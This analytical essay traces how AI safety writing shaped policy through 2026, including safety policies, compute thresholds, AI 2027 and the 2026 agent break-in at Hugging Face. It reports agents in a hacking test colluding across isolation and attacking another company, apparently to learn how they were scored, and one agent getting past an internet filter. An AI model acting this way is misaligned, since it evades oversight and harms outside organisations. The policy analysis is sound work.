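
A *frontier safety policy* is a developer's published document tying dangerous AI capabilities to required safeguards. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, says in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that it introduced the concept in 2023. METR has an interest in that claim, so it is worth checking.

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published on 26 September 2023 when the group was still called ARC Evals, proposed that developers state in advance which abilities they could handle safely with their current protections, and what they would do if a model went beyond them. For example, if tests showed that a model could help people make biological weapons, the developer would hold back the model until it could prevent that use, and would stop developing more models with that ability until its security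 was good enough to keep terrorists from stealing them. METR hoped this would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI and to people who thought it was too early to worry, since development would stop only if tests found dangerous abilities.

METR asked for five things. Its later survey counts how many of the twelve company policies in force in December 2025 contained something similar.

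| What METR asked for in 2023 | What the twelve policies contained in December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Limits: abilities that would make it unsafe to continue | 9 set capability thresholds |
| Protections: safeguards against theft and misuse | 11 cover theft of the model, 12 cover safeguards on its use |
| Evaluation: tests that catch dangerous abilities early | 9 say when or how often to test, 7 promise to draw out a model's full abilities |
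| Response: readiness to pause | 8 give conditions for halting development, 9 for halting release |
| Accountability: ways for others to check | 12 describe some form of oversight |

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's essay, so the essay can't have caused the policy. But METR wrote that it had already been consulting several parties on the idea, and Anthropic's announcement credited ARC Evals with the framework that inspired its approach. The evidence that METR influenced Anthropic is therefore strong, but the influence came through private advice. Only companies that wrote their policies later could have learned from the public essay.

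The policy of Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, shows METR's influence in its wording. It lists "autonomous replication and adaptation" among its dangers, which was METR's term for an AI's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles. Most other companies left the term out and concentrated on biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. METR had more success spreading this type of document than its own research topic.

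In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety policies for frontier AI, and four more joined later. METR's first comparison of these policies, that August, covered three, and the 2025 edition covers twelve. The other eight signatories had not fully complied. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six of them as having no safety framework, including Mistral AI in France and Zhipu AI in China. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had covered only AI that runs on its devices.

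Governments then put parts of the idea into rules. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model hasn't reached. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and explain how they set and assess capability thresholds. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares these rules with the Seoul promises and finds a shared core, including a published safety plan, assessment of dangerous capabilities and measures to prevent catastrophe. The rules differ more on details such as incident reporting, where New York gives developers 72 hours while California and the EU vary the deadline with the incident's severity.

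The evidence linking responsible scaling to California's law is strong. In its 2023 essay, METR noted that a California state senator had already discussed responsible scaling in a press release. That senator, Scott Wiener, later wrote SB 53. For the EU and New York, the link is only plausible, because by 2025 drafters could copy from companies, the Seoul text or one another. METR had hoped for roughly this route from company policy to law, and wrote that company policies would give the world practice, and people with experience, for writing regulation later.

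The promise to pause fared worse. SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks, but it mostly lets them decide what to include, and they can make changes if they publish their reasons. A developer can therefore delete a promise to pause and still comply. The EU code is stricter, since signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable, but they decide for themselves what counts as acceptable.

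In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. As Barnett and colleagues' determinism would predict, Anthropic dropped a promise that was harder to keep and retained easier ones, such as publishing documents.

The pledge's designers at METR had anticipated this problem, but the pledge failed anyway. METR's 2023 proposal allowed a company to continue if it judged its rivals' work unacceptably dangerous, provided it had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation. The company would then have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe. METR also wrote that voluntary commitments wouldn't be enough, and a month later it edited the proposal because some readers feared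 it would make company policies look like a substitute for law.

It's also hard to tell how often the surviving parts change a decision. OpenAI's policy requires extra safeguards, even during development, once a model reaches a "Critical" level of ability. In September 2026 the company applied that label to a model for the first time, because of its hacking skills, and restricted access to those skills. OpenAI might have done so without a written threshold, for fear of lawsuits. But the threshold gave the company a name for the situation and a public standard that others could hold it to.

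### Training-compute thresholds

A law about the most capable AI models has to define which models it covers. Nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists, so researchers suggested using the number of arithmetic operations needed to train it, which a developer can estimate beforehand. In July 2023 Markus Anderljung of GovAI and colleagues from universities, think tanks and AI companies gave 10²⁶ operations as an example of a threshold regulators might use. Less than four months later, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

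The drafters could plausibly have taken the number from the paper, but the match is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because officials like round numbers. A threshold of 10²⁴ would have covered many models that worried nobody, and one of 10²⁸ would have covered no models for years. That leaves 10²⁵, 10²⁶ and 10²⁷. Drafters who had never seen the paper and picked one of these three at random would still have matched it a third of the time.

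The order's own influence is easier to establish. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office, in January 2025, but SB 53 defines a frontier model by the same computing threshold and the same unusual phrase, "integer or floating-point operations". Someone starting afresh would be unlikely to choose those words, so the match is strong evidence that the threshold came from the order.

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, the best-known model of its day, took about 2 × 10²⁵. By that estimate, GPT-4 exceeded the European threshold but reached only about a fifth of the American one. Outsiders could make this comparison only because someone had published estimates for models whose makers kept the figures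 secret.

The European Commission cites Epoch AI's research in its questions and answers on general-purpose models. It published these after legislators had settled the text of the Act, so the research may not have influenced the law. But Epoch AI says it advised the Commission's research centre during 2023, the year in which negotiators added the threshold. It could plausibly have influenced the number they chose, though no public evidence shows that it did. The British government also cited Epoch AI in a discussion paper for its 2023 AI Safety Summit, and the Dutch government cited it in its policy on generative AI. In these cases Epoch AI supplied measurements rather than warnings, and officials can use measurements whatever they think of the danger.

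### "Situational Awareness"

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published a book-length series of essays called "Situational Awareness". He argued that AI would give a decisive advantage to whichever country led in it, that the Chinese Communist Party would soon realise this and that the free world's survival was at stake. As Transformer recounts, he called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power stations to stay ahead. He also expected the US government to take charge of the effort in something like the Manhattan Project.

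That November the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of tasks people can. The recommendation came five months after Aschenbrenner's essays, made the same comparison and had the same goal. But anyone who wants a large, urgent American technology programme is likely to think of the Manhattan Project. Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, reportedly told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. It is therefore only just plausible that Aschenbrenner's essays influenced the commission.

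Aschenbrenner's ideas had a more visible effect on investment, because he could act on them himself without needing officials to adopt them. Shortly after publishing *Situational Awareness*, he used its argument to raise money for a hedge fund of the same name, which invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

### AI 2027

A team led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario described the next few years month by month, following what the team thought most likely to happen next at each point. It recommended no policy. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it "went mega viral", and Rodriguez and Cox, writing for 80,000 Hours, put its readership in the millions.

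In the story, a leading American company builds an AI in March 2027 that can program better than its best engineers. Hundreds of thousands of copies then work on AI research. According to Inference Magazine's *AI 2027*, a sympathetic but critical review, the story assumes that these copies make research 5 times as fast, and that better systems raise this to 25 times by July and 250 times by November, when a year's progress takes about a day and a half. China is close behind, so the American government must choose between racing and slowing down. If it races, the AI eventually kills everyone. If it slows down, people survive, but whoever controls the AI holds enormous power.

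In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist, that he had read the scenario. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might continue while America stopped.

People who wanted a pause disagreed about what Vance's answer meant. Some thought it showed that the scenario had failed completely, since he still saw a pause mainly as a way to lose to China. Others found it remarkable that a vice president had discussed a pause without dismissing it, and they thought his question about China was reasonable. One short answer is weak evidence for either view. Douthat brought up the pause, so the exchange doesn't even show that Vance got the idea from reading *AI 2027*.

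No American policy can be clearly traced to *AI 2027*. Three months after the scenario appeared, the Trump administration published an AI plan that aimed at "global dominance" and promised to remove regulatory barriers. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that in spring 2026 officials were reviving government review of powerful models before release, an idea they had once mocked. Trump then signed an order that set up voluntary evaluation and early access for the government, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. But the idea of pre-release review dated from the Biden administration, before *AI 2027* was published, and by 2026 the newest models were good enough at hacking to worry officials even if they had never read a scenario.

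Researchers inside AI companies may be more important readers of *AI 2027* than a vice president. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that if AI moves as fast as the story suggests, there will be no time for popular campaigns or safety laws, and everything will depend on people inside the companies. In the story, disaster follows after researchers let their AIs think and communicate in "neuralese", a stream of numbers that people can't read. Alexander hoped that real researchers facing the same choice would remember it as the decision that doomed humanity. If that happens, it will happen in a private meeting, and comparing public documents won't detect it.

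### A case for racing China?

A more serious charge is that readers took *AI 2027* as a reason to speed up. An ambitious official could finish the story believing that whoever builds superintelligence (AI better than the best people at everything) will dominate the world, and that China is a few months behind. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3* reports one speaker's view that *AI 2027* and "Situational Awareness" help bring about the race they describe. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, similarly argues that Kokotajlo's team inadvertently strengthens a harmful story. Ngo would rather reject the premise that building superintelligence means winning, because a country could lose control of the AI it builds.

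Kokotajlo responded to Ngo's criticism by telling Lawfare that his team writes about the race because policymakers in Washington already think in those terms, and the team wants to start from their view and show them a way out. He added that Ngo may be right.

The dates support Kokotajlo on one point, because American fears of losing an AI race were already too widespread for *AI 2027* to have created them. According to Transformer, those fears took hold in 2017, when China announced that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. In the Senate in 2018, Mark Zuckerberg used the threat of Chinese competition to argue against regulation. In January 2025, three months before *AI 2027* came out, the head of Scale AI bought a full-page ad in The Washington Post to tell Trump that America must win "the AI War".

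*AI 2027* could still have strengthened that belief, but the officials most involved don't seem to have adopted its version, in which the race is to build superintelligence. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, who oversaw AI policy there, described winning as getting the world to run on American technology. Both men wanted to beat China at selling chips and software. The evidence that *AI 2027* made the American government race harder is as weak as the evidence that it made the government more cautious.

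### How the forecast has held up

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, thinks the scenario had a lot of influence, all of it bad. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, written after Kokotajlo moved his estimate to a later date, he calls it "a work of fiction, not a work of science" and claims that America has built its whole national policy on a fantasy. He also says such stories are practically marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic, which raise money by persuading investors that AGI is near.

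The claim about policy is hard to reconcile with Krishnan's dismissal of imminent AGI. Marcus himself says Krishnan was angry at having been misled about the date. That is some evidence that the scenario damaged its authors' standing with an official they might have wanted to persuade, although he may never have been open to persuasion.

When Kokotajlo, its lead author, began writing *AI 2027*, he gave such AI an even chance of arriving by 2027. By the time he published, he had moved that date to 2028, so the year in the title was already slightly too early in his view, though few readers will have noticed the difference. He moved the date to 2030 late in 2025 and back to about 2028 by August 2026, so the postponement that Marcus announced lasted less than a year.

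The story's predictions have had mixed results so far. Alexander expected AI to frighten people first with hacking and later with biological weapons. That fits 2026 well, including the July incidents in which AI systems being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers. The main prediction, that companies would automate AI research, isn't due until 2027, so, as Kokotajlo pointed out, its absence in mid-2026 means little. Anthropic estimated that its own model led about a quarter of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, which is far more than a year earlier.

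The scenario's revenue forecast now looks more plausible than sceptics thought, though it may still prove too high. Inference Magazine considered it unreasonable for the scenario to give the leading company $120 billion in revenue by the second quarter of 2027, when OpenAI expected to reach $125 billion only in 2029. In September 2026 unnamed sources put OpenAI's annual rate near $70 billion. If they were right, the rate had more than tripled since 2025 and would need to grow by about another 70% in some nine months to match the scenario.

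The reviewer's main objection is still open. AI researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments, which need scarce computing power. In the scenario, 200,000 artificial programmers share about 5 million advanced chips for experiments, or 25 each. The reviewer doubts that this would be enough to keep them busy, and expects them to make research 1.2 to 3 times as fast, not 5 times. If he is right, the later stages would also take longer to arrive, because each depends on the one before.

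### AI 2040: Plan A

On 9 July 2026 Kokotajlo's group published a sequel, "AI 2040: Plan A", which it gave first to Axios. This time the group made a recommendation, and the story assumes that governments follow it and traces the consequences year by year. Kokotajlo calls the method *scenario scrutiny*. Many plans sound sensible until someone writes out how they would work in practice and finds the problems.

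The authors set out five options for the United States. Plan D is to race at full speed. Plan C is to slow down by a few months while keeping ahead of China, and Plan B adds efforts to hold China back, from stricter export controls to sabotage. Plan S is to shut down development. Plan A, which they favour, is a deal with China that both sides can verify. In their scenario, the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

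The deal depends on openness. All new AI research and training would take place in special data centres with inspectors from several countries, and the operators would publish everything that happened there. Each side could then see whether the other was cheating, and scientists everywhere could look for dangerous methods. Companies that fell behind could learn from the leaders, which should stop one firm or country from gaining all the power. Data centres used only to answer customers' questions would remain private, but the connections between their chips would be slow, to make training there very inefficient.

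This creates a new danger, because the world would keep building computers while the deal lasted. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing power makes AI research about three times as fast, so a hundred times as much makes it roughly ten times as fast. A last step to superintelligence that would have taken a year when the deal began might then take five weeks when it collapsed. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, compares the extra computers to dry tinder. The proposed remedy is to give both governments switches that can destroy the new data centres. As a cruder safeguard, America could build its centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, so that each could easily seize the other's.

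Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* treats the deal with China as a premise so absurd that the rest is hard to take seriously. Kokotajlo had already told Axios' *First look* (2026) that it's good to recommend what would help "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen". Friedman would have agreed, since he thought ideas could wait years for a crisis. A better criticism came from readers who noticed that almost nothing important happens in the story until the two countries reach their deal. Within a month Kokotajlo said he possibly regretted this. He now thinks serious regulation at home would be easier to get and would make the deal more likely.

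After OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face that July, the team also raised its odds of Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered its odds of Plan D from 30% to 20%. By the team's own estimate, this accident did more for its cause in a few weeks than it could claim for its essay.

It is too early to expect much evidence that "AI 2040" has influenced policy or law. After it appeared, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition asking for governments to have the power to slow development, but only the timing links the petition to the essay. The American and Chinese governments agreed in September to talk about AI incidents, but governments alarmed by accidents would have wanted to do that anyway. Both are weak evidence of influence. Later cases should be easier to judge because Plan A includes many proposals that a committee would be unlikely to think of independently,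 such as published training records, shared kill switches and American data centres in Mongolia. If a treaty ever requires any of these, it will be fairly clear that the idea came from the essay.

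## Whether AI policy lacks ideas or political will

By the time Kokotajlo's group published "AI 2040", governments had not adopted most earlier AI safety proposals. Some campaigners conclude that the field has enough ideas and too few people asking officials to adopt them. If they are right, even a good new essay adds little, and its author would do more good meeting the people who write laws. Two campaigners have argued this at length, and the second half of 2026 provided a rough test.

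### The case for advocacy

*An Activist View of AI Governance* (Green-Lowe, 2025) argues that good policy ideas don't spread by themselves. Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied Congress for strong AI safety laws until it closed in 2025. He expects companies to adopt a cheap technique that makes AI models more reliable, because they already want reliable products. But they have the money and the motive to fight a law that limits what they can release.

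A proposal also has to get someone's attention. Green-Lowe imagines a congressional aide who works 3,000 hours a year and covers six policy areas, which leaves 500 hours for each. If an area contains 20 topics and each topic has 25 competing proposals, each proposal gets one interrupted hour a year. An aide who has never studied computing can't get through a technical paper in that time, so someone has to explain it in person.

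Charbel-Raphaël Segerie makes a similar case from Europe, where he runs CeSIA, a French think tank that briefs officials on AI risk. Segerie (2026), in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, describes four levels that a policymaker can reach:

- *Level 0:* knows that serious people think there is a big problem.
- *Level 1:* is convinced that AI poses an existential risk.
- *Level 2:* actively pushes for measures against it.
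- *Level 3:* keeps pushing even when it is costly or nobody else will.

He uses "political will" to mean how far up his levels the people who make, enforce and report on policy have moved. He thinks the 100 to 1,000 most influential of these people matter most, and that most of them have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. He roughly estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met in international forums were below Level 0.

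His best evidence that a lack of ideas isn't holding AI policy back is a list of cheap measures that nobody enforces. For example, biosecurity experts have long wanted companies that make synthetic DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences. The Trump administration's AI plan mentioned this screening, which still isn't compulsory.

Segerie also cites estimates by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt of what political will could achieve. Greenblatt had put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if companies race, as in Plan D of "AI 2040", and 7% under a strong international agreement like Plan A. After Segerie's essay appeared, Greenblatt told him the benefit now looked significantly smaller, and Segerie changed the 7% to 19%. A drop from 45% to 19% would still be large, but both numbers are one forecaster's judgement.

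Green-Lowe sums up the argument as a product, Q × P, where Q is the quality of the field's ideas and P is the power of its advocacy. If P is close to zero, even good ideas achieve almost nothing. He counted 202.5 full-time researchers in American AI governance and 55.75 advocates, about 3.6 to one, and says advocates should outnumber researchers.

The formula supports some shift from research to advocacy, though perhaps less than either man wants. Suppose Q rises in proportion to the number of researchers and P in proportion to the number of advocates. Dividing the same people equally would then raise the product by 48%. Segerie suggests that three advocates for every researcher might even be right, but that would raise it by only 11%. A ratio that high makes sense only if the ideas already exist and will stay useful, so that researchers have little to add. Green-Lowe and Segerie both more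 or less believe this.

Both writers also have a stake in the answer. Green-Lowe's series opens with an appeal for donations to CAIP, and Segerie tells readers to discount his view because his think tank does the kind of work he recommends.

### Where the numbers come from

Green-Lowe based his count on job titles from public websites and LinkedIn, and he decided who counted as a researcher and who as an advocate. He didn't publish the list, though he offered to show it to people with a good reason. He left out CAIP's own ten staff because he expected them to lose their jobs. Including them as advocates lowers the ratio of researchers to advocates to 3.1. Some researchers also brief officials, and when he allowed for that, the ratio was almost three to one. So "about three to one" seems a fair description of the United States in 2025, if one accepts his categories.

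Segerie says 40 current members of Congress have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, and that the number doubles roughly every 5.5 months. His source is a tracker kept by the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. In a later comment he gives the figure as 39 (18 Republicans and 21 Democrats). Either figure is about 7% of Congress.

The 5.5-month doubling time doesn't fit the rest of his account. He says the count started from "a handful" in early 2023. Doubling every 5.5 months for the roughly 41 months since then would multiply it about 175 times, so 40 members in mid-2026 would imply fewer than one member at the start. If "a handful" means five, growth to 40 took three doublings, or one about every 14 months. The faster rate could describe only a recent spurt.

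It is also hard to tell from the count what the members want. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on LessWrong, used one language model to search for every member's statements on AI and another to score them. It found that roughly 20 members took AGI seriously. It describes one of them, Representative Rick Crawford, as worried only about losing the race to China. A member like that could add to Segerie's total and still vote for faster development.

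Lawmakers had also been talking about AI more than legislating on it for some time. In a hearing in June 2025, reported in Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, Representative Jill Tokuda called artificial superintelligence one of the largest existential threats "that we face right now". At a roundtable in 2026, other members had different worries, according to an article on Rep. Dave Min's website. One asked about AI pornography that uses a real person's likeness, and another feared that military AI might refuse on moral grounds to kill, which is nearly the opposite of the danger Segerie wants them to see.

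The United Nations invited written submissions for the Global Dialogue on AI governance, and Segerie's team searched all 1,534 for exact words. "Cyber" appeared in 518 of them, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. But people can fear an AI takeover without using that word. A commenter used an AI model to check every submission for concerns about loss of control or similar dangers and found them in 108, or 7%. Segerie replied that loss of control isn't the same as existential risk. He reviewed 64 submissions that his own software had flagged and found that about nine, or 0.6% of all submissions, mentioned extinction or human disempowerment.

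So the share that raises the problem is 0.07%, 0.6% or 7%, depending on what one looks for. All three figures are low, but the highest is a hundred times the lowest, and the lowest is most likely to be quoted. More than 200 submissions also called for "red lines", limits that no AI developer may cross. Some organisations evidently want strict rules but choose not to describe the worst case. Segerie describes a joint submission by about ten groups, most of which had signed a call for red lines. It named no specific risk because the groups feared that officials would stop reading.

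### What research contributes

Defenders of research reply that advocates rely on credibility that researchers have earned. *AI 2027* reached a vice president partly because it was vivid, but most of the work behind it was research, which gave people a reason to take it seriously. A famous scientist such as Yoshua Bengio can do more for AI safety than many full-time campaigners. Green-Lowe partly agrees. He thinks the first eminent computer scientist to support a policy transforms its prospects and the third helps, but the tenth does little more than add to a survey count.

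Advocates also need to be able to answer questions. A congressional aide who takes the danger seriously may ask why programmers can't just write the right goals into the system, or why existing laws aren't enough. A skilled lobbyist with no technical knowledge will struggle with the first question, and the meeting may do more harm than good.

Some critics worry that advocacy could succeed before anyone knows what to ask for. Segerie reports Richard Ngo's argument that raising the alarm without concrete proposals can lead people to join the AI race or found new AI companies. Segerie partly agrees, but says that clear requests now exist, such as enforcing the European code of practice. Dean Ball, who prefers light regulation, objects that hurried laws may lock in the wrong approach. Segerie attributes their disagreement to different estimates of how likely a catastrophe is. If the chance were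 about even, the harm from a clumsy law would be small by comparison.

Green-Lowe's own essays weaken the claim that the ideas are ready. One lists "orphaned" policies, his term for good ideas that nobody has fleshed out and no politician has taken up. The lack of political backing is a problem of will, but someone also has to write the details, because a legislature can't enact "audit the most powerful models" until someone has defined a model, an auditor and what counts as failing the audit. Both camps could probably agree that the field produces too many general papers and too little usable legal text. CAIP was one of the few groups that drafted whole bills, and its former staff feared that nobody would continue the work.

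The evidence on persuasion doesn't clearly favour conversation over writing either. Segerie cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, and concludes that officials need to hear the message many times. In Coppock and colleagues' experiment, a single opinion article shifted elite readers by 0.28 standard deviations. These numbers alone favour the article, but the studies differ in topic and method, and an official can ignore an article more easily than walk out of a meeting.

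Other research can improve advocacy. One professional advocate, commenting on Segerie's essay, described an experiment in which about 3,500 people each read about one of eleven harms from AI. Extinction resonated least. Reading about AI-enabled warfare made people more worried about extinction than reading about extinction did. The commenter also doubted that officials' beliefs are the main obstacle, arguing that American politicians respond mostly to donors and voters.

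### The end of the Center for AI Policy

In two years CAIP's staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional offices and persuaded three of them to change draft bills. CAIP also endorsed a candidate, Tom Kean Jr., who later questioned AI companies in a letter that echoed its survey of candidates. CAIP plausibly influenced the letter, although the claim comes from a former employee. It did not get the law it most wanted, which would have required licences for the most powerful AI systems.

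CAIP closed because it ran out of money, and the people involved disagree about why. Green-Lowe blames the funders, who he thinks were mostly academic researchers and judged grants too informally to see the value of lobbying. The former employee partly agrees, and estimates that less than 3% of AI safety funding goes to direct advocacy. But he also blames problems within CAIP. It hired too quickly and put people in jobs that didn't suit them, its leaders disagreed about strategy, and two members of the founding team left early. People who know the funders told him these problems mattered more than any dislike of advocacy, which partly changed his mind.

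Other AI advocacy groups raised money in the same period, which suggests that funders weren't rejecting AI advocacy altogether. They may still have demanded more of advocates than of researchers. Funders say they are cautious because bad lobbying can make an issue partisan, a greater harm than the time wasted by a bad paper. CAIP's closure is therefore weak evidence for either side.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

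Segerie thinks the main objection is that advocates should wait for an accident to make their case. Aviation and nuclear power got their strictest rules after disasters. He answers that an accident changes policy only if people are already prepared to recognise what it means, and that a sufficiently convincing accident was unlikely to come in time. He says researchers had once expected everyone to stop work if an AI was caught deceiving its developers, but when Anthropic published such a result, experts argued about whether it counted.

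Segerie's essay was online by 11 July 2026. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, when they were supposed to be taking a test of their hacking skills. METR investigated and reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. At the end of the month, Anthropic said its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

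Politicians reacted within weeks to the break-in, which, unlike a paper about deception, needed no interpreting. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act". It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in a "loss-of-control scenario", according to a news report on Lieu's office website. In early September Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and repeated his call for a pause (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). Common Dreams describes the bill as a response to security lapses at the AI companies.

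Employees of AI companies used the "Pacing the Frontier" petition to campaign for government powers to slow development. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposing three steps: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on how fast to advance, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed, and promised to match that commitment.

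On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI) signed what the White House called an accord on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Trump also issued an executive order that day. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

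Four older or newer proposals found a taker in these months.

| Proposal | Early publication | Adopter | Date (2026) | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | METR's 2023 essay asked for ways for others to check; a California bill vetoed in 2024 required yearly audits | Illinois | 6 July | State law |
| | | Six companies, in the White House accord | 29 September | Voluntary |
| Embedded evaluators | Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Anthropic, then OpenAI | September | Voluntary |
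| Training pauses | An open letter of March 2023 asked for six months; METR proposed conditional pauses that September | OpenAI | August and September | The company's own decision |
| | | Anthropic, for some higher-risk training | August | The company's own decision |
| US–China incident channel | Unclear; the model is the Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963 | Both governments | 25–26 September | Political agreement |

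Of these measures only the Illinois law binds companies, and the governor signed it before the break-in. California's and New York's laws also predate July. These three laws are evidence against some advocates' claim that legislators act only after something has gone wrong. Earlier alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model, which had shown a new level of hacking skill in the spring, may have helped the Illinois law pass. Segerie concedes that Mythos may have done more for political awareness of cyber risks than all campaign groups combined.

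The pauses covered only some of OpenAI's work. The company stopped part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In late September it said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved software tools. The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's report, says the September pause followed an incident on 20 September in which an agent got round an internet filter and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press connects that pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI stopped alone to fix its own safeguards, which is closer to what METR had proposed than to the 2023 letter's request that every laboratory stop together.

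### What happened by December

The U.S. and Chinese governments described their agreement in almost the same words, except that Washington wrote "SI" and Beijing wrote "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). They promised a channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

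In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still describing the direct channel as an aim of the talks, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. After Trump met Xi Jinping in China that month, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. On the same trip, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

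The companies made more progress on the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they met officials on 3 December and accepted deadlines. They are to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to set minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by the January date. CNA's list doesn't mention embedded evaluators. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported in the autumn that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force, but the commitments made in December are still voluntary.

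Congress was slower. In late November, Representative Yassamin Ansari was still urging it to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and said this couldn't wait until 2027.

### Preparation, shock or self-interest

The break-in explains the timing best. Trump's administration had spent more than a year resisting AI regulation, and two months after the attack it was arranging audits. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) likewise connects the new bills in Congress to fears that developers were losing control of their models. The attack also seems to have affected the accord's wording. In the text CNA quotes, one purpose of its controls is that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", and such access is a fair description of what happened to Hugging Face.

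But a break-in doesn't determine the policy response, and politicians who had seen the same attack variously proposed a kill switch, a ban, a hotline and an auditor. Kingdon's theory predicts that they would choose ideas that already existed, and mostly they did. It is harder to show that AI policy writing had made those ideas available. The accord combines internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, which is roughly how American law has required listed companies to check their accounts since 2002, so any corporate lawyer could have suggested it. By the standard used earlier for tracing documents, the link from AI research to the accord is weak.

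Amodei's essay more plausibly had an effect, because Altman's promise followed it within days and referred to the same commitment. But Amodei ran Anthropic, one of the companies concerned, so he didn't have to persuade it. OpenAI would probably have taken much longer to answer a think tank that published the same proposal.

Company interests explain which proposals succeeded. CAIP had drafted a licensing law years before the crisis, but nobody in power took it up when the crisis came. The measures that companies accepted let them choose their own auditors and keep operating. OpenAI's call in September for mandatory national rules may also have served its interests, since a single federal law could be easier to comply with than separate ones in California, New York and Illinois.

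Self-interest in this narrow sense can't explain everything. OpenAI gave up weeks of training in a race it badly wants to win, and Reuters reported that it shelved the October release of a new model that hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits. The company may have slowed down to protect itself from lawsuits and further break-ins. If so, the accident changed what was in its interest, so self-interest and the accident would both help explain what it did.

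Green-Lowe and Segerie were right, against their critics, that governments weren't held back by a shortage of broad ideas, since proposals for audits and pauses had been published for years. But Segerie was too pessimistic about accidents. One happened at almost the same time as he published, and it moved the White House further in eleven weeks than advocates had in years. Nobody has shown that advocates had already briefed the officials who responded, as his theory requires. Such meetings are private, though, so it may still be true.

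The accord also lacks auditing standards, and more meetings won't produce them. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026), the companies stressed in December that standards for auditing their internal safety controls still have to be developed, and they plan to coordinate through their own industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. The first auditors are due to start work before those standards exist, and the companies will write the standards if independent researchers don't.

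## Whether early AI warnings sped up AI development

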